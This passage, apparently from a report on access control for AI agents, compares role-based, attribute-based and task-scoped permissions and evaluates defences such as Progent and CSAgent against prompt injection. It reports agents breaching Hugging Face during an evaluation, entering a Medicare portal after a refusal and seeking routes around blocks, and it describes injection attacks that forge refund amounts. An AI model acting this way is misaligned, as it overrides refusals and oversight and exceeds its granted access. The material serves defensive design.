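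In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the case. It plans to create a regulator that can penalise AI companies, and it is considering making it a criminal offence to fail to prevent harm by a model. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) notes that the official announcement gave no deadlines or penalties and did not define an out-of-control model.

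These penalties put pressure on the party that can retrain or contain the agent, but they work slowly, and an agent can issue a refund in seconds. The shop still needs to refuse bad requests or hold large refunds long enough for someone to examine them.

### Unwritten norms

Written policies for staff leave out many rules, such as telling employees not to invent a colleague to approve a refund. AISI had not told its agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to gain access or approval). It had seemed unclear whether models trained to follow their developers' intentions needed that instruction.

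Most researchers would also accept a refusal to release data. Infobae reports that the agent in the Medicare case received a refusal and then got into the portal anyway. OpenAI's account, in News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), mentions difficulties in obtaining the information but no refusal. In both accounts, the agent responded to the setback by trying another route.

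Permissions that are harmless separately can also cause trouble together. *When "Who Are You?" Is No Longer Enough* (Banerjee, 2026) describes a retailer's agent that could read transaction records and write to a draft ledger. The agent combined the two in a way no employee would have approved, and the result attracted regulators' attention. If the account is accurate, the agent used valid credentials beyond their purpose, but Banerjee doesn't name the retailer, so readers can't check it.

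Agents do follow some norms that their task doesn't spell out. Several of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, and one rejected a proposal to email the owner of a dataset under dubious circumstances. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, but OpenAI did not report how much of the drop came from the instructions alone.

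The refund queue would be safer with a list of permitted actions and everything else refused by default, following Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe principle. The shop could also suspend a task after a refusal until Ana has looked at it. Otherwise the agent may look for a route that nobody thought to forbid.

### Slowly changing duties

Companies usually change an employee's permissions when she changes jobs, and review them every few months. This works fairly well because her duties change slowly, but an agent may sort tickets in the morning and prepare accounts in the afternoon. Banerjee has worked with companies where one agent identity used the same standing permissions for eight workflows of very different risk.

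An agent's work can also change during a single task without anyone assigning it new duties. One of OpenAI's agents recorded that it had begun with an exploit challenge and had since "diverged" into work for the group. A permission review a few months later would have come too late. Permissions that expire with the task suit an agent better, but Ana or the shop's software must then define each task narrowly enough for the limits to be effective.

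### The agent as one more workload

Some security specialists would say that none of this is new. Companies already run many workloads, which are programs with their own identities and permissions. A backup program, for example, has no conscience or fear of dismissal, runs day and night, and may exist in a thousand copies that change with every software update. Companies also already deal with malware and with people who fall for fraudulent emails. They might only need to apply established remedies, such as separate identities, short-lived credentials, narrow permissions, isolated networks and prompt patching.

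NIST partly shares this view, since it wants agents to have the identity foundation that workloads already use (Biometric Update). *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) quotes Timnit Gebru, director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, who says more bluntly of the July intrusion that Hugging Face found someone using bots to exploit security vulnerabilities. Described this way, the incident is an ordinary attack by software, and the company that ran the software is responsible. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry that the breaches there were "not super sophisticated" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

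Much of the evidence supports the workload view. Somebody had left a Victorian access key and the 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed. OpenAI had given many workloads one shared credential. Services Australia's portal had a flaw that its own testers could confirm once they knew about it. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and recommends ordinary security hygiene as the most effective response.

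OpenAI also had monitoring that it did not apply to these evaluations. It estimates that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. A conventional alert did go off on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call team advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

The workload view is harder to reconcile with what happened next. After agents caused an outage in the package service, OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials. Over that day and the next, it also removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable paths and reported the flaw to the service's developer. These are sound measures for a misbehaving workload, but evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had found another unknown flaw, reached the internet and rebuilt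 their message board.

A backup program that finds its usual route blocked will normally fail or try the same route again. An agent may look for a different one, as an attacker would. Existing access rules can still apply, but a company would need to use the ones it has for hostile code on a program it has deliberately given credentials and work. Anderson's panel was already considering hostile programs on a shared machine in 1972, but in practice companies usually trust their own software more than they would hostile code.

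Past requests are also a much poorer guide to the permissions an agent needs than to those an ordinary program needs. An administrator can watch a backup program for a month and remove any permission it never uses, because the same code will probably make the same kinds of request next month. The shop's refund agent may make different kinds of request, because each one depends on what a customer writes and which version of the model reads it.

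## How much can roles limit an agent?

If an agent's past requests are a poor guide to what it will need, the shop can instead set permissions according to the agent's job, as in role-based access control (RBAC). An administrator attaches permissions to roles, such as refund clerk, and assigns people to those roles. When Ana changes jobs, the shop changes her role instead of editing her permissions one by one.

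Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996) set out a family of formal models in *Role-Based Access Control Models*. They expected roles to be fairly stable, because an organisation's functions usually change less often than the people who perform them. They defined a user as a human being for simplicity, but noted that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots".

### The formal model

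The base model has four sets: users U, roles R, permissions P and sessions S. A permission approves a kind of access to one or more objects, such as refunding up to $200 on an order. Two relations connect users and permissions through roles:

- User assignment, UA ⊆ U × R, contains the pair (u, r) when user u holds role r.
- Permission assignment, PA ⊆ P × R, contains the pair (p, r) when role r carries permission p.

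A user can hold many roles, and many roles can carry the same permission. To use a role, the user opens a session and activates some of the roles that UA gives them. Each session s belongs to one user throughout, but its set of active roles, roles(s), can change. The system allows permission p in session s exactly when:

there is a role r in roles(s) such that (p, r) ∈ PA

A session can perform an operation if any one of its active roles permits it, so the session has the combined permissions of all its active roles. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) specified this rule as a function called CheckAccess, along with functions for adding and dropping active roles. The American National Standards Institute approved the final version of the standard in 2004.

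Roles can also form a hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of its juniors. Suppose the shop has a trainee role that can read orders and, above it, a clerk role that can also edit customer records and refund up to $500. When Ana, a clerk, activates her role, CheckAccess also accepts her requests to read orders, because the clerk role inherits that permission from the trainee role.

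If the shop gave the agent the clerk role, the agent would have all of Ana's permissions. It would also gain any permission the shop later added to the trainee role, even if the administrator had only Ben in mind. The agent should therefore have its own role outside the staff hierarchy.

### One role for the whole queue

Suppose this role carries eight permissions, which cover three subtasks:

| Subtask | Permissions needed | Idle permissions, out of 8 |
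|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | List the queue, read a ticket, open its attachments | 5 |
| Look up orders | Read the order, its payment record and its refund history | 5 |
| Issue refunds | Refund up to $200, reply to the customer | 6 |

Over the three steps, the agent holds 24 permissions in total and leaves 16 of them, or two thirds, idle. In general, if k subtasks divide n permissions among them without overlap, the average idle share is (k − 1)/k. With ten subtasks, it would be 90%. The idle share is smaller when subtasks need some of the same permissions.

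The count gives every permission equal weight, although an unneeded right to issue refunds is more dangerous than one to list the queue. The agent can issue refunds while it reads text written by customers.

The count also assumes a particular plan. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can choose among plans that need different resources. The agent might settle one claim without opening the payment record but need that record for the next.

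### Switching roles

The shop could split the combined role into three and activate only the one the current subtask needs, so no permission would be idle at any step. Sandhu and colleagues intended sessions for this kind of use, with a powerful role normally kept inactive until the user needs it.

In *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control*, Li, Byun and Bertino argue that systems should be free to allow only one active role per session, which the standard rules out. An administrator could then review each role separately. If users can activate several roles at once, the administrator must consider every combination, of which there are 7 for three roles and 1,023 for ten. A single-role system requires someone to create a new role before a user can combine permissions from different roles, whereas a multi-role system allows the combination unless someone forbids it.

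If the agent switched roles for every subtask, it would need 120 role activations to handle 40 tickets with three subtasks each. The blog tianpan.co calls this "role thrashing" and warns that it floods audit logs. The agent would need only three activations if it read every ticket first, then looked up every order, then issued every refund. But text from all 40 tickets would then be in its context when the refund role became active.

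Parallel jobs can also interfere with each other. Suppose two jobs share a session, and the first activates the refund role to pay a claim. Before the payment goes through, the second activates the ticket role to read another ticket. If the session allows only one active role, the first job loses the refund role and its payment fails. If the session allows several, the second job reads a customer's text with the refund role active. Separate sessions solve both problems, but the shop then has more credentials to issue and track.

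Removing a role from a running agent raises a similar timing problem. Ferraiolo and colleagues let implementers decide whether to end the affected session, deactivate the role or wait for the session to finish. Waiting may do little harm when an employee is about to go home, but an agent could work through the rest of the queue while it still has the role.

In the 1996 model, users decide when to activate their roles. The function that adds a role to a session checks that the user holds the role and owns the session, but it doesn't require a reason. If the agent counts as the user, the language model makes this choice after reading the tickets. If the text of a ticket can get the model to issue a refund, it can probably also get the model to activate the refund role first.

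Ana could approve each switch, but NIST's caution about too many approval requests applies here. The program around the model could instead follow a fixed rule, such as activating the refund role only after a successful order lookup. Sandhu and colleagues treat control of such sequences as outside RBAC, so the shop would have to add it.

Even if the agent switches roles at the right times, a false claim in a ticket can still lead to a refund in the third step, when the agent is supposed to have the refund role.

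Skilder, the system described in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026), lets the agent load roles itself as it works and keeps each one available for the rest of the session. In the shop, the agent would have no idle permissions while reading its first ticket, three while looking up the order and six while issuing the refund. From the second ticket on, it would hold all eight permissions, as with the combined role.

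Skilder fixes the list of roles an agent may load when the session starts. In one test, a user asked for ordinary support and then claimed that a manager had verbally approved deleting some accounts. When the agents could see every tool, they responded safely in 35 of 60 trials across six models. When the list contained only the basic support role, they responded safely in all 60. A multi-agent system with a restricted roster also scored 100%, which suggests that the fixed restriction mattered more than how agents loaded their roles. The researchers work for the company behind Skilder and tested a simulated authorization layer rather than the live product.

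### A role as an upper bound

Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, propose using a role as a fixed upper bound on an agent's permissions, with a narrower grant inside it for each step. In their example, a planner gives an agent a customer-feedback task, the role DataReader and two tools, one for reading files and one for summarising text. A predefined table lists what DataReader may do. If the plan also includes a tool for sending messages, the system refuses to run it because the role doesn't permit sending messages.

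In Ana's case, the role would carry the eight permissions and the grant for reading tickets would contain three of them. The role would be the agent's ceiling in the intersection rule. It would stay the same from one ticket to the next, so the system would not have to switch roles. The system would still need a way to work out the narrower grants for each task, which is a separate problem.

In this proposal the planner, usually a language model, also chooses the role. The agent could therefore do anything that the most powerful role available to the planner permits, so the shop should limit in advance which roles the planner may choose.

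A developer can also omit the inner grant. In CrewAI, a framework that Del Rosario and colleagues discuss, a task's list of tools overrides the agent's longer list. If the task has no list, the agent can use every tool on its own list.

Role inheritance could also loosen the limit on an agent, unless the shop sets a separate maximum. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes maximum permission sets that an agent cannot exceed, whatever its roles inherit.

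Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, estimated how much each layer contributes, using 600 synthetic tasks for a fictional company with six departments. The baseline agent held all 15 permissions, each weighted from 1 to 3 by risk. A role ceiling for each department removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure. Adding a classifier that predicted which permissions each task needed raised the reduction to 84.4%.

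The second figure overstates the classifier's performance because it also counts needed permissions that the classifier wrongly removed, which happened in 21 of the 100 test tasks. The first figure depends on how broad the roles were, and a company with a narrower role for each kind of agent could probably remove more permissions. Still, a role that covers a whole department's work can't remove many permissions from an agent doing one small part of it.

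### Roles in current products

Some identity products already let administrators assign roles to agents much as they do to people. WSO2's *Access control for agents* describes how an administrator of the company's identity server opens a role and selects the agents that should have it. One suggested role, for customer support agents, covers customer databases, knowledge bases and ticket systems. That may suit a general support agent, but an agent that only clears a refund queue needs much less access.

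Microsoft (2026) advises companies to assign agents explicit roles and warns against overly broad ones. According to Microsoft's documentation, its identity service, Entra, lets administrators assign some administrative roles to agents but blocks many of the most powerful ones. Compass Security (2026) lists Global Administrator and Group Administrator among the blocked roles. These blocks help even when a company's own administrator is careless.

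A role can grant more access than its name suggests. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a flaw in Entra let holders of the Agent ID Administrator role take over the identities of programs unrelated to agents. They could make themselves owners of such an identity, add their own credentials and sign in as that program. Microsoft has since patched the flaw.

### Measurements of excess permissions

The largest recent measurement of permission use covers people rather than agents. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* examines 2.4 million users and 3.6 billion application permissions, and finds that users exercised 4% of their permissions over 90 days. Some of the unused permissions may be needed for rare work, such as closing the annual accounts. Oso also sells permission controls, so it benefits if the unused share looks large. The figure is relevant to agents that inherit a user's access,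 but it doesn't show how much excess access agents have when companies give them their own roles.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis of several cloud services, in which identities, including automated ones, used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study that found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs for software projects) had more privileges than they needed. In a third result it cites, a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, six agents chose a tool with excessive privileges in more than 30% of cases, although a less privileged one would have sufficed.

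In a survey reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. Claw Times reports a sample of 445 IT and security professionals. Zenity, which sells security and governance software for AI, commissioned the survey. This self-reported result doesn't show how many permissions the agents held or used.

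A company could find its own agents' unused permissions by subtracting the permissions they use from those they hold. *Ajar* (2026) points out that the most dangerous permissions may never appear in a log, because an agent doesn't use them in a normal run. It proposes testing the defence with calls that the agent did not make, to see which ones it allows. The shop could likewise try a refund on an order outside the queue before a customer's ticket prompts the agent to do so.

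### What roles still do well

Roles make permissions easier to review. The proposed NIST standard requires functions that list every user with a given role and every role a given user holds. With these, the shop can find all ten copies of its refund agent, and it can change their permissions together by editing one role. The standard makes the function that lists a role's permissions optional, but the shop needs it too, because a reviewer can't tell from the name "refund agent" what the role allows.

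Roles can also help an auditor, who can compare each action with the role that permitted it. This works only if the log identifies the agent. Microsoft's list of known issues in Entra included audit logs that did not distinguish agent identities from other identities.

The main advantage of roles is that no prompt can expand the agent's permissions. Text in a ticket may lead the agent to try to edit a customer's record, but the system refuses the request if the agent's role doesn't include that permission. This holds only if the agent can't change roles or role assignments, either directly or through another identity it can control. Sandhu and colleagues keep administrative permissions separate from ordinary ones, which makes it easier to avoid giving an agent that ability by mistake.

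Roles are too coarse for some of the limits an agent needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege must cover the tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs them, the arguments of each call, the data that comes back and any authority the agent passes on. A shop can easily use a role to withhold the refund tool from an agent or cap each refund at $200. But to confine the agent to the 40 orders in today's queue, the shop would need a separate permission for each order and would have to rewrite the role for every new queue.

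## Can permissions follow the task and its context?

The shop would not have to rewrite anything for a new queue if its rule could look up which tickets are in the queue today. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) allows this. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in a guide for US federal agencies, define it as a method that evaluates attributes of the subject, the object, the operation and, in some cases, the environment against a policy. With "principal" for subject and "resource" for object, the decision is a function of four inputs:

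decision = f(principal, action, resource, circumstances)

An attribute is a recorded fact about one of these inputs, such as the amount of a refund, the buyer of an order or the time of day. A role can be an attribute of the principal, so an attribute rule can grant the same permissions as a role and add conditions to them. The system reads the attributes when the request arrives, so a request that succeeds today may fail tomorrow.

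Suppose the shop lets the agent issue a refund only if the amount is at most $200, the ticket is in today's queue, and the order belongs to the customer who wrote the ticket. As an attribute rule, this becomes:

permit the refund if amount ≤ 200 and queue date of ticket = today and buyer of order = author of ticket

Relationship-based access control reaches its decision by searching through stored relations. OpenFGA works this way. The shop might store four relations:

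- The refund agent works on today's queue.
- Today's queue contains ticket 31.
- Cara wrote ticket 31.
- Cara bought order 5521.

When the agent asks to refund order 5521, the system looks for a chain of relations that leads from the agent to the order. It finds one through the queue, the ticket and Cara. The refund rule in this form is:

permit the refund if a chain agent → queue → ticket → author → order exists and amount ≤ 200

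The shop has to attach the amount as a separate condition because it is not a relation between two stored things. Relations work well for questions of ownership, and a search along the same chain can list every order the agent may refund. Someone also has to keep the relations up to date. If nobody deletes the first relation this evening, the agent can still refund today's orders tomorrow.

Either form stops a customer from getting a refund on somebody else's order. But if Cara has bought ten things, her one ticket makes all ten orders eligible for a refund, because the rule doesn't require the ticket to be about the order. The agent could pay her $2,000 without breaking the rule.

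### A grant for one task

A task-scoped permission is a grant that the shop creates for one task, limits to certain arguments and a certain time, and then withdraws. For the refund queue, it could work as follows:

1. Ana asks the agent to clear the queue. Ordinary code in the shop's systems lists the 40 open tickets, reads the order number recorded with each, and checks that the ticket's author bought that order. It doesn't read what the customers wrote.
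2. The code creates a grant for refunds of up to $200 on those 40 orders, valid until 5 pm.
3. A policy gate compares the tool and arguments of each call with the grant and refuses anything outside it.
4. The code deletes the grant when the agent finishes, or at 5 pm if that comes first.

Cara's ticket now makes only one of her orders eligible. The refund service still needs its running totals to stop repeated refunds on that order.

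The shop can compute this grant in advance because a queue is a list. Many tasks are less predictable. If Ana tells the agent to do whatever her manager asks for in the latest email, someone has to read the email to know which permissions the agent needs. The agent may then have to read other messages, and an attacker may have written one of them.

### Progent: a policy for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, April 2025, later revised) uses a language model to write the permissions for each task and ordinary code to enforce them. A policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the call's arguments. The conditions can compare numbers, test whether a value is in a list, or match a text pattern. One rule for Ana's agent might allow the refund tool when the amount is at most 200 and the order number is one of the 40.

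A condition can refer only to constants and the arguments of the call. It can't look up who bought an order, so to enforce ownership, the policy needs a list of order numbers that something else has already checked.

For every call, the gate selects the rules for that tool and checks those that forbid the call before those that allow it. The first rule whose conditions hold determines the outcome, and if none holds, the gate blocks the call. No model is involved in this step. When a call is blocked, the agent by default receives an error message that gives the reason and encourages it to try other tools or arguments. This helps the agent continue legitimate work, but it can also encourage the agent to look for a way around the rules. Instead of returning this message, a rule can end the run or refer the call to the user.

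The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before the agent reads anything from outside. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that a colleague has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The agent then finds that the list includes posting a summary of recent mail to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so it needs tools for reading mail and posting messages, which the first policy blocks.

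Progent handles such changes in stages. A model first decides whether the policy may need an update, and at this point it sees the agent's call but not the result. If the answer is yes, a model reads the result and drafts a new policy. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, then compares the two policies. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. The new policy P′ is a narrowing if:

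A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Anything else counts as an expansion. Progent applies narrowings immediately but requires approval for expansions. The deployer can send expansions to a person for review, set approval rules for particular tools, or automatically approve or deny them all. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink, even if a hostile email has influenced the model that drafts the updates.

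Narrowing a policy can still do damage. Suppose the policy allows refunds of up to $200 on any order, and a malicious support ticket leads the model to restrict refunds to the attacker's own order. The new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked, but it prevents the agent from refunding anyone else.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of email, banking, travel and chat tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o acted as the agent and also wrote the policies. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it.

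Progent approved every expansion automatically in these runs, to represent a careless user. The runs therefore test how well GPT-4o wrote policies, but not the protection that approval is meant to add. The first policy, with no updates, brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5%. With human review of the policies, it fell to 0%, but the researchers assumed a reviewer who would reject a malicious address and never allow payments to just anyone. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so such a reviewer would see few requests.

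The researchers also left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. They argue that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs, and that even a person couldn't detect these two. The customer's false report of a broken item is the same kind of attack.

### Progent on harder tasks

AgentDojo suits a policy written in advance. Only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). They built 60 tasks that all require this. For example, an agent at a checkout page might find a prompt to log in first. Their tasks also offer more tools, an average of 33 compared with 20 in AgentDojo, and take about twice as many steps.

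Progent still stopped nearly all attacks, but the agents completed far less work. The researchers found that it assigned permissions poorly when there were many tools, and its mistakes accumulated over a long task until it had blocked almost every useful tool. They cite the Progent paper under an earlier title, so they may not have tested the current design. They also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation.

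*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of attack, which leaves the agent on its assigned task but tries to change a detail, such as the amount of a refund. Progent gave little protection against these attacks and still blocked some legitimate work.

| Test | Model | Attack success, without and with Progent | Tasks completed when there was no attack, without and with Progent |
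|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, by Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 39.9%, 1.0% | About the same |
| *AgentDyn* | GPT-4o | 37.8%, 1.7% | 53.3%, 6.7% |
| *AgentDyn* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6%, 1.6% | 51.7%, 25.0% |
| *Beyond Instruction Override* | Mean of five models | 17.0%, 15.4% | 95.3%, 74.9% |

In *INFUSE* (2026), a version of Progent adapted to shell commands reduced the amount of work agents completed by 64% to 75% on three of four models. This result applies only to that adaptation, and a policy for free-form commands is probably harder to write than one for a few well-defined tools.

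These results support using Progent for tasks like Ana's, which need only a few tools and a known list of orders. They offer less support for using it in open-ended work, unless somebody is available to correct the policy.

### The context space: policies for each intent

Developers can write policies in advance for each purpose a user might have, instead of writing a new policy for every task. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, prefer this because policies written during a task vary from one attempt to the next. They had a model write policies for the same functions several times, at the setting that minimises randomness. The versions had an average similarity of only 0.76, where 1 would presumably mean identical.

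Their system, CSAgent, gives each application a file called a context space. The file lists the application's functions, the intents a user might have in calling each one, and the conditions that apply to each intent. Deleting a file, for example, has different conditions depending on the purpose:

| User's intent | Conditions for deleting the file |
|---|---|
| Clean up temporary files | It is in a temporary directory and is old enough |
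| Remove a specific file | The user's request mentions it, and the system doesn't depend on it |
| Organise many files | It is a verified duplicate or outdated, and a recent backup exists |

During development, a language model reads an application's documentation or source code and drafts these conditions. Developers can then correct them, and every user gets the same version. Because this happens only once, developers can use a stronger model than they would want to run during every task.

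When a user gives the agent a task, a second model reads the request, selects matching intents from the file and extracts details such as a recipient's name. Before each function runs, CSAgent finds the policy for that function and intent and checks its conditions against current values. These values may come from the request, the operating system or the agent's own call. If a condition fails, CSAgent asks the user to decide or gives the agent guidance on what to do instead.

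A click on a screen doesn't include a function name, so CSAgent uses the click's coordinates to identify the button and then looks up the function it triggers. The development tools have already worked out which function each button triggers from the application's source code.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the model, CSAgent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 47.2% to 2.0%. The share of ordinary tasks that agents completed under attack also fell, from 53.8% to 35.5% overall and from 64.8% to 18.1% in the Slack tasks. The researchers had marked web pages and emails as untrusted, so CSAgent blocked many actions that depended on them. They also ended a task at the first failed check, though a real user might have let it continue. Ana's agent would face the same difficulty because its whole job depends on text from customers.

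Gong and colleagues report that CSAgent stops 99.36% of attacks, a geometric mean over AgentDojo and two other benchmarks. For the other two, the researchers created the attacks themselves by pairing a user's request with an action that didn't match it. These pairs test whether CSAgent detects a mismatch, but they don't involve an attacker trying to mislead an agent.

The paper also contains a proof that CSAgent never executes an unsafe operation. For functions that are safe only under some conditions, the proof defines "safe" as meeting every condition in the policy, so it can't show that the developers chose the right conditions.

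### Answers other than yes and no

Progent and CSAgent either allow or block a call. *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent should often do something in between. In its example, a senior manager and a junior analyst each ask for a summary of a quarterly financial report. The manager gets the detailed figures and client information. The analyst gets an overview that leaves out the sensitive figures, masks the clients' names and describes the company's strategy only in general terms. The paper calls this approach information governance. It is a position paper and reports no experiments.

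Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, found good evidence that agents need help judging what to disclose in a given context. They tested 15 agents that worked across applications such as email, calendars and to-do lists. Twelve of them disclosed information inappropriate to the context in more than half of the scenarios. Blocking access to the mailbox would have prevented some of these leaks, but an agent that handles email needs that access.

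Ana's agent needs to know that a customer paid $150 by card, but not the full card number. The payment service could mask the number every time, and the shop could test that it does. A summary or paraphrase is harder to test, since a model writes it anew each time and may leave in a detail that identifies someone. Omissions can also mislead the agent. If an order's history leaves out an earlier refund, the agent may refund the customer twice.

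An agent has fewer options between full permission and refusal when it acts than when it discloses information. The shop can pay part of a refund or hold the payment for Ana, but a $150 transfer has no equivalent of paraphrasing, which lets an agent share information without disclosing all of it.

### Judging intent

Li, Huang and colleagues also propose that the system consider why someone wants the information. This is sensible because the same action can be right for one purpose and wrong for another. The agent may open a payment record to settle a claim, but not to answer a ticket that asks for the customer's address. Unlike a list of permitted tools, a permission that depends on the purpose could distinguish these cases.

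But a system has to infer a purpose from what the user wrote and what the agent has done, and people can lie about their reasons. Ben could say he needs a customer's record for a refund when he is only curious. The position paper gives the judgement to a separate reasoning engine because the agent's main model is open to prompt injection. However, the engine must read some of the context to judge it, and a customer may have written that part, so the engine may be open to injection too. The proposal would combine a language model with formal logic to make decisions easier to verify, but verification wouldn't help if the model had already inferred the wrong intent.

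*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) recommends hard enforcement wherever someone can define a policy precisely, and probabilistic methods for inherently vague policies. The policy generator in *Sapien* (2026) similarly prompts its model to write tests that code can run, and to use an AI check only for properties that code can't test.

In the shop, code can check the amount, the queue and the buyer. A model could help judge whether a photo shows a broken cup or whether a request fits the purpose of the task. The safest design would let that judgement stop a refund or send it to Ana, but never approve one that the fixed rules forbid. A customer who misleads the model could then get only refunds that the fixed rules would have allowed anyway.

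### Who writes the rules

The most practical objection to this approach is that somebody still has to write those fixed rules. Many organisations have only a written policy that they tell the model to follow. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes customer-service tools that carry out any well-formed call, even when it relies on an unverified claim by the user. An engineer can add a check for each clause of the policy, but *NOMOS* (2026) points out that the engineer then replaces the model as the bottleneck. In two of the three benchmarks that Gong and colleagues used, applications averaged 120 or more policies each.

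A model can do much of the work of drafting permission rules. *NOMOS* translates written policies into checks on tool calls and verifies those checks before use. In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts the rules during development and a program compiles them into a deterministic checker. In both cases, people can inspect the rules before any agent depends on them.

Translation can introduce mistakes. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) cites earlier work in which models invented entities and attributes. A draft for the shop might test a customer's "trust level" that no database records. Software can catch this by comparing the rule with a list of real attributes. That check won't catch a draft that allows $200 per order when the shop meant $200 per customer, so somebody who knows the refund policy has to read the draft.

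That effort makes sense for Ana's queue, because one rule serves every queue from then on. Few shops would pay an engineer to write a policy for a one-time task, so the practical options there are a model-written policy or a broad permission.

Progent lets people set permanent rules alongside those the model writes for each task. The shop could forbid refunds above $200, and no task rule could override this. But permanent rules that allow something also take precedence, so if the shop permanently allowed refunds of up to $200, the agent could issue them even during a task for which the model had allowed none. The shop should therefore use permanent rules mainly to forbid things.

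### Rules written before and after reading

A model that misunderstands the task can write a bad rule. *Environment Steering* (2026) acknowledges that its generated policies may be too strict in some places and too permissive in others, even though people corrected the first ten and used some of them as examples. The lost work in *AgentDyn* shows how serious such errors can become.

An attacker can also mislead the model, but only through text that it reads. If the shop finalizes the rules before the agent opens a ticket, the rules may be wrong, but no customer can have influenced them through the tickets. Rules that a model computes afterwards may be wrong and may also be influenced by an attacker. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that a hostile tool result could lead Progent to relax its own limits. That criticism appears to concern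 the earlier design. In the current design, the solver detects any expansion of permissions, but this helps only if whoever approves expansions is careful.

Shi and colleagues tried several attacks on the update step, including planted text containing requests for more tools. The attacks raised the success rate only slightly, even with automatic approval. The result is encouraging, but it depends on how well the model resisted those particular texts.

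Human approval has a weakness too. If the agent asks Ana to approve the $480 refund and gives a reason taken from the ticket, she is also reading the attacker's text. The request should show where the reason came from.

Attribute rules often don't need to change after the agent starts reading. For example, the shop can require in advance that the buyer of an order be the author of the ticket, and the gate then looks up the names for each ticket. This is an advantage over policies that consist of constants, which a model has to update whenever it learns something new.

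### Forged attributes

An attribute rule is only as reliable as the values it uses. Zhang and colleagues include a case similar to Ana's. A user asks an agent to resolve a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the order record. The record supports a refund of $899.99, but the amount claimed in the buyer's evidence is $1,074.99.

The buyer can tell the agent to pay the larger sum. He can also write that policy adds a $175 repair cost to refunds for damaged items, that a smaller refund will trigger a chargeback, or that the displayed price leaves out a repair allowance. With no defence, direct demands succeeded in 15.0% of runs across the benchmark and false rules in 21.2%. One defence that removes suspicious text cut the success of direct demands to 2.4%. False statements about the current situation, such as a refund total that somebody had supposedly authorised, still succeeded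 in 12.1% of runs under that defence because they looked like ordinary information.

Progent rarely stopped these attacks because the agent needed the refund tool and had to learn the amount during the task. In a closer analysis of two models, Progent blocked 5 of the 64 calls that agents using GLM-5 made with the attacker's values, and 3 of the 52 made by agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Zhang and colleagues suggest accepting each important argument only from a source that has the authority to set it. For the shop's refund rule, the sources could be:

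| Value | Source to use | Risk if the value comes from the ticket's text |
|---|---|---|
| Amount due | The order's payment record | The customer adds an invented repair cost |
| Queue date | The ticket system's clock | An old claim passes as a new one |
| Author of the ticket | The account that submitted it | The customer poses as somebody else |
| Buyer of the order | The order record | The customer claims another person's order |

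The gate can look up these four values without relying on the agent. Tracking the source of every value that passes through the agent's context is harder, because it requires labels that stay attached to the data.

Checking sources doesn't help with the false report of a broken item. If the shop takes the customer's word for the damage, the customer is the authorised source, so the false report is a lie but not a prompt injection as Zhang and colleagues define it. The shop needs independent evidence, such as the returned item, before it pays.

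## What do mandatory rules and data labels add?

The payment record is a better source for a refund amount than the customer's ticket, but once the agent has read both, they are text in the same context. The shop can track the difference by labeling data and setting rules for which labels may affect which actions. Such rules are usually a form of mandatory access control.

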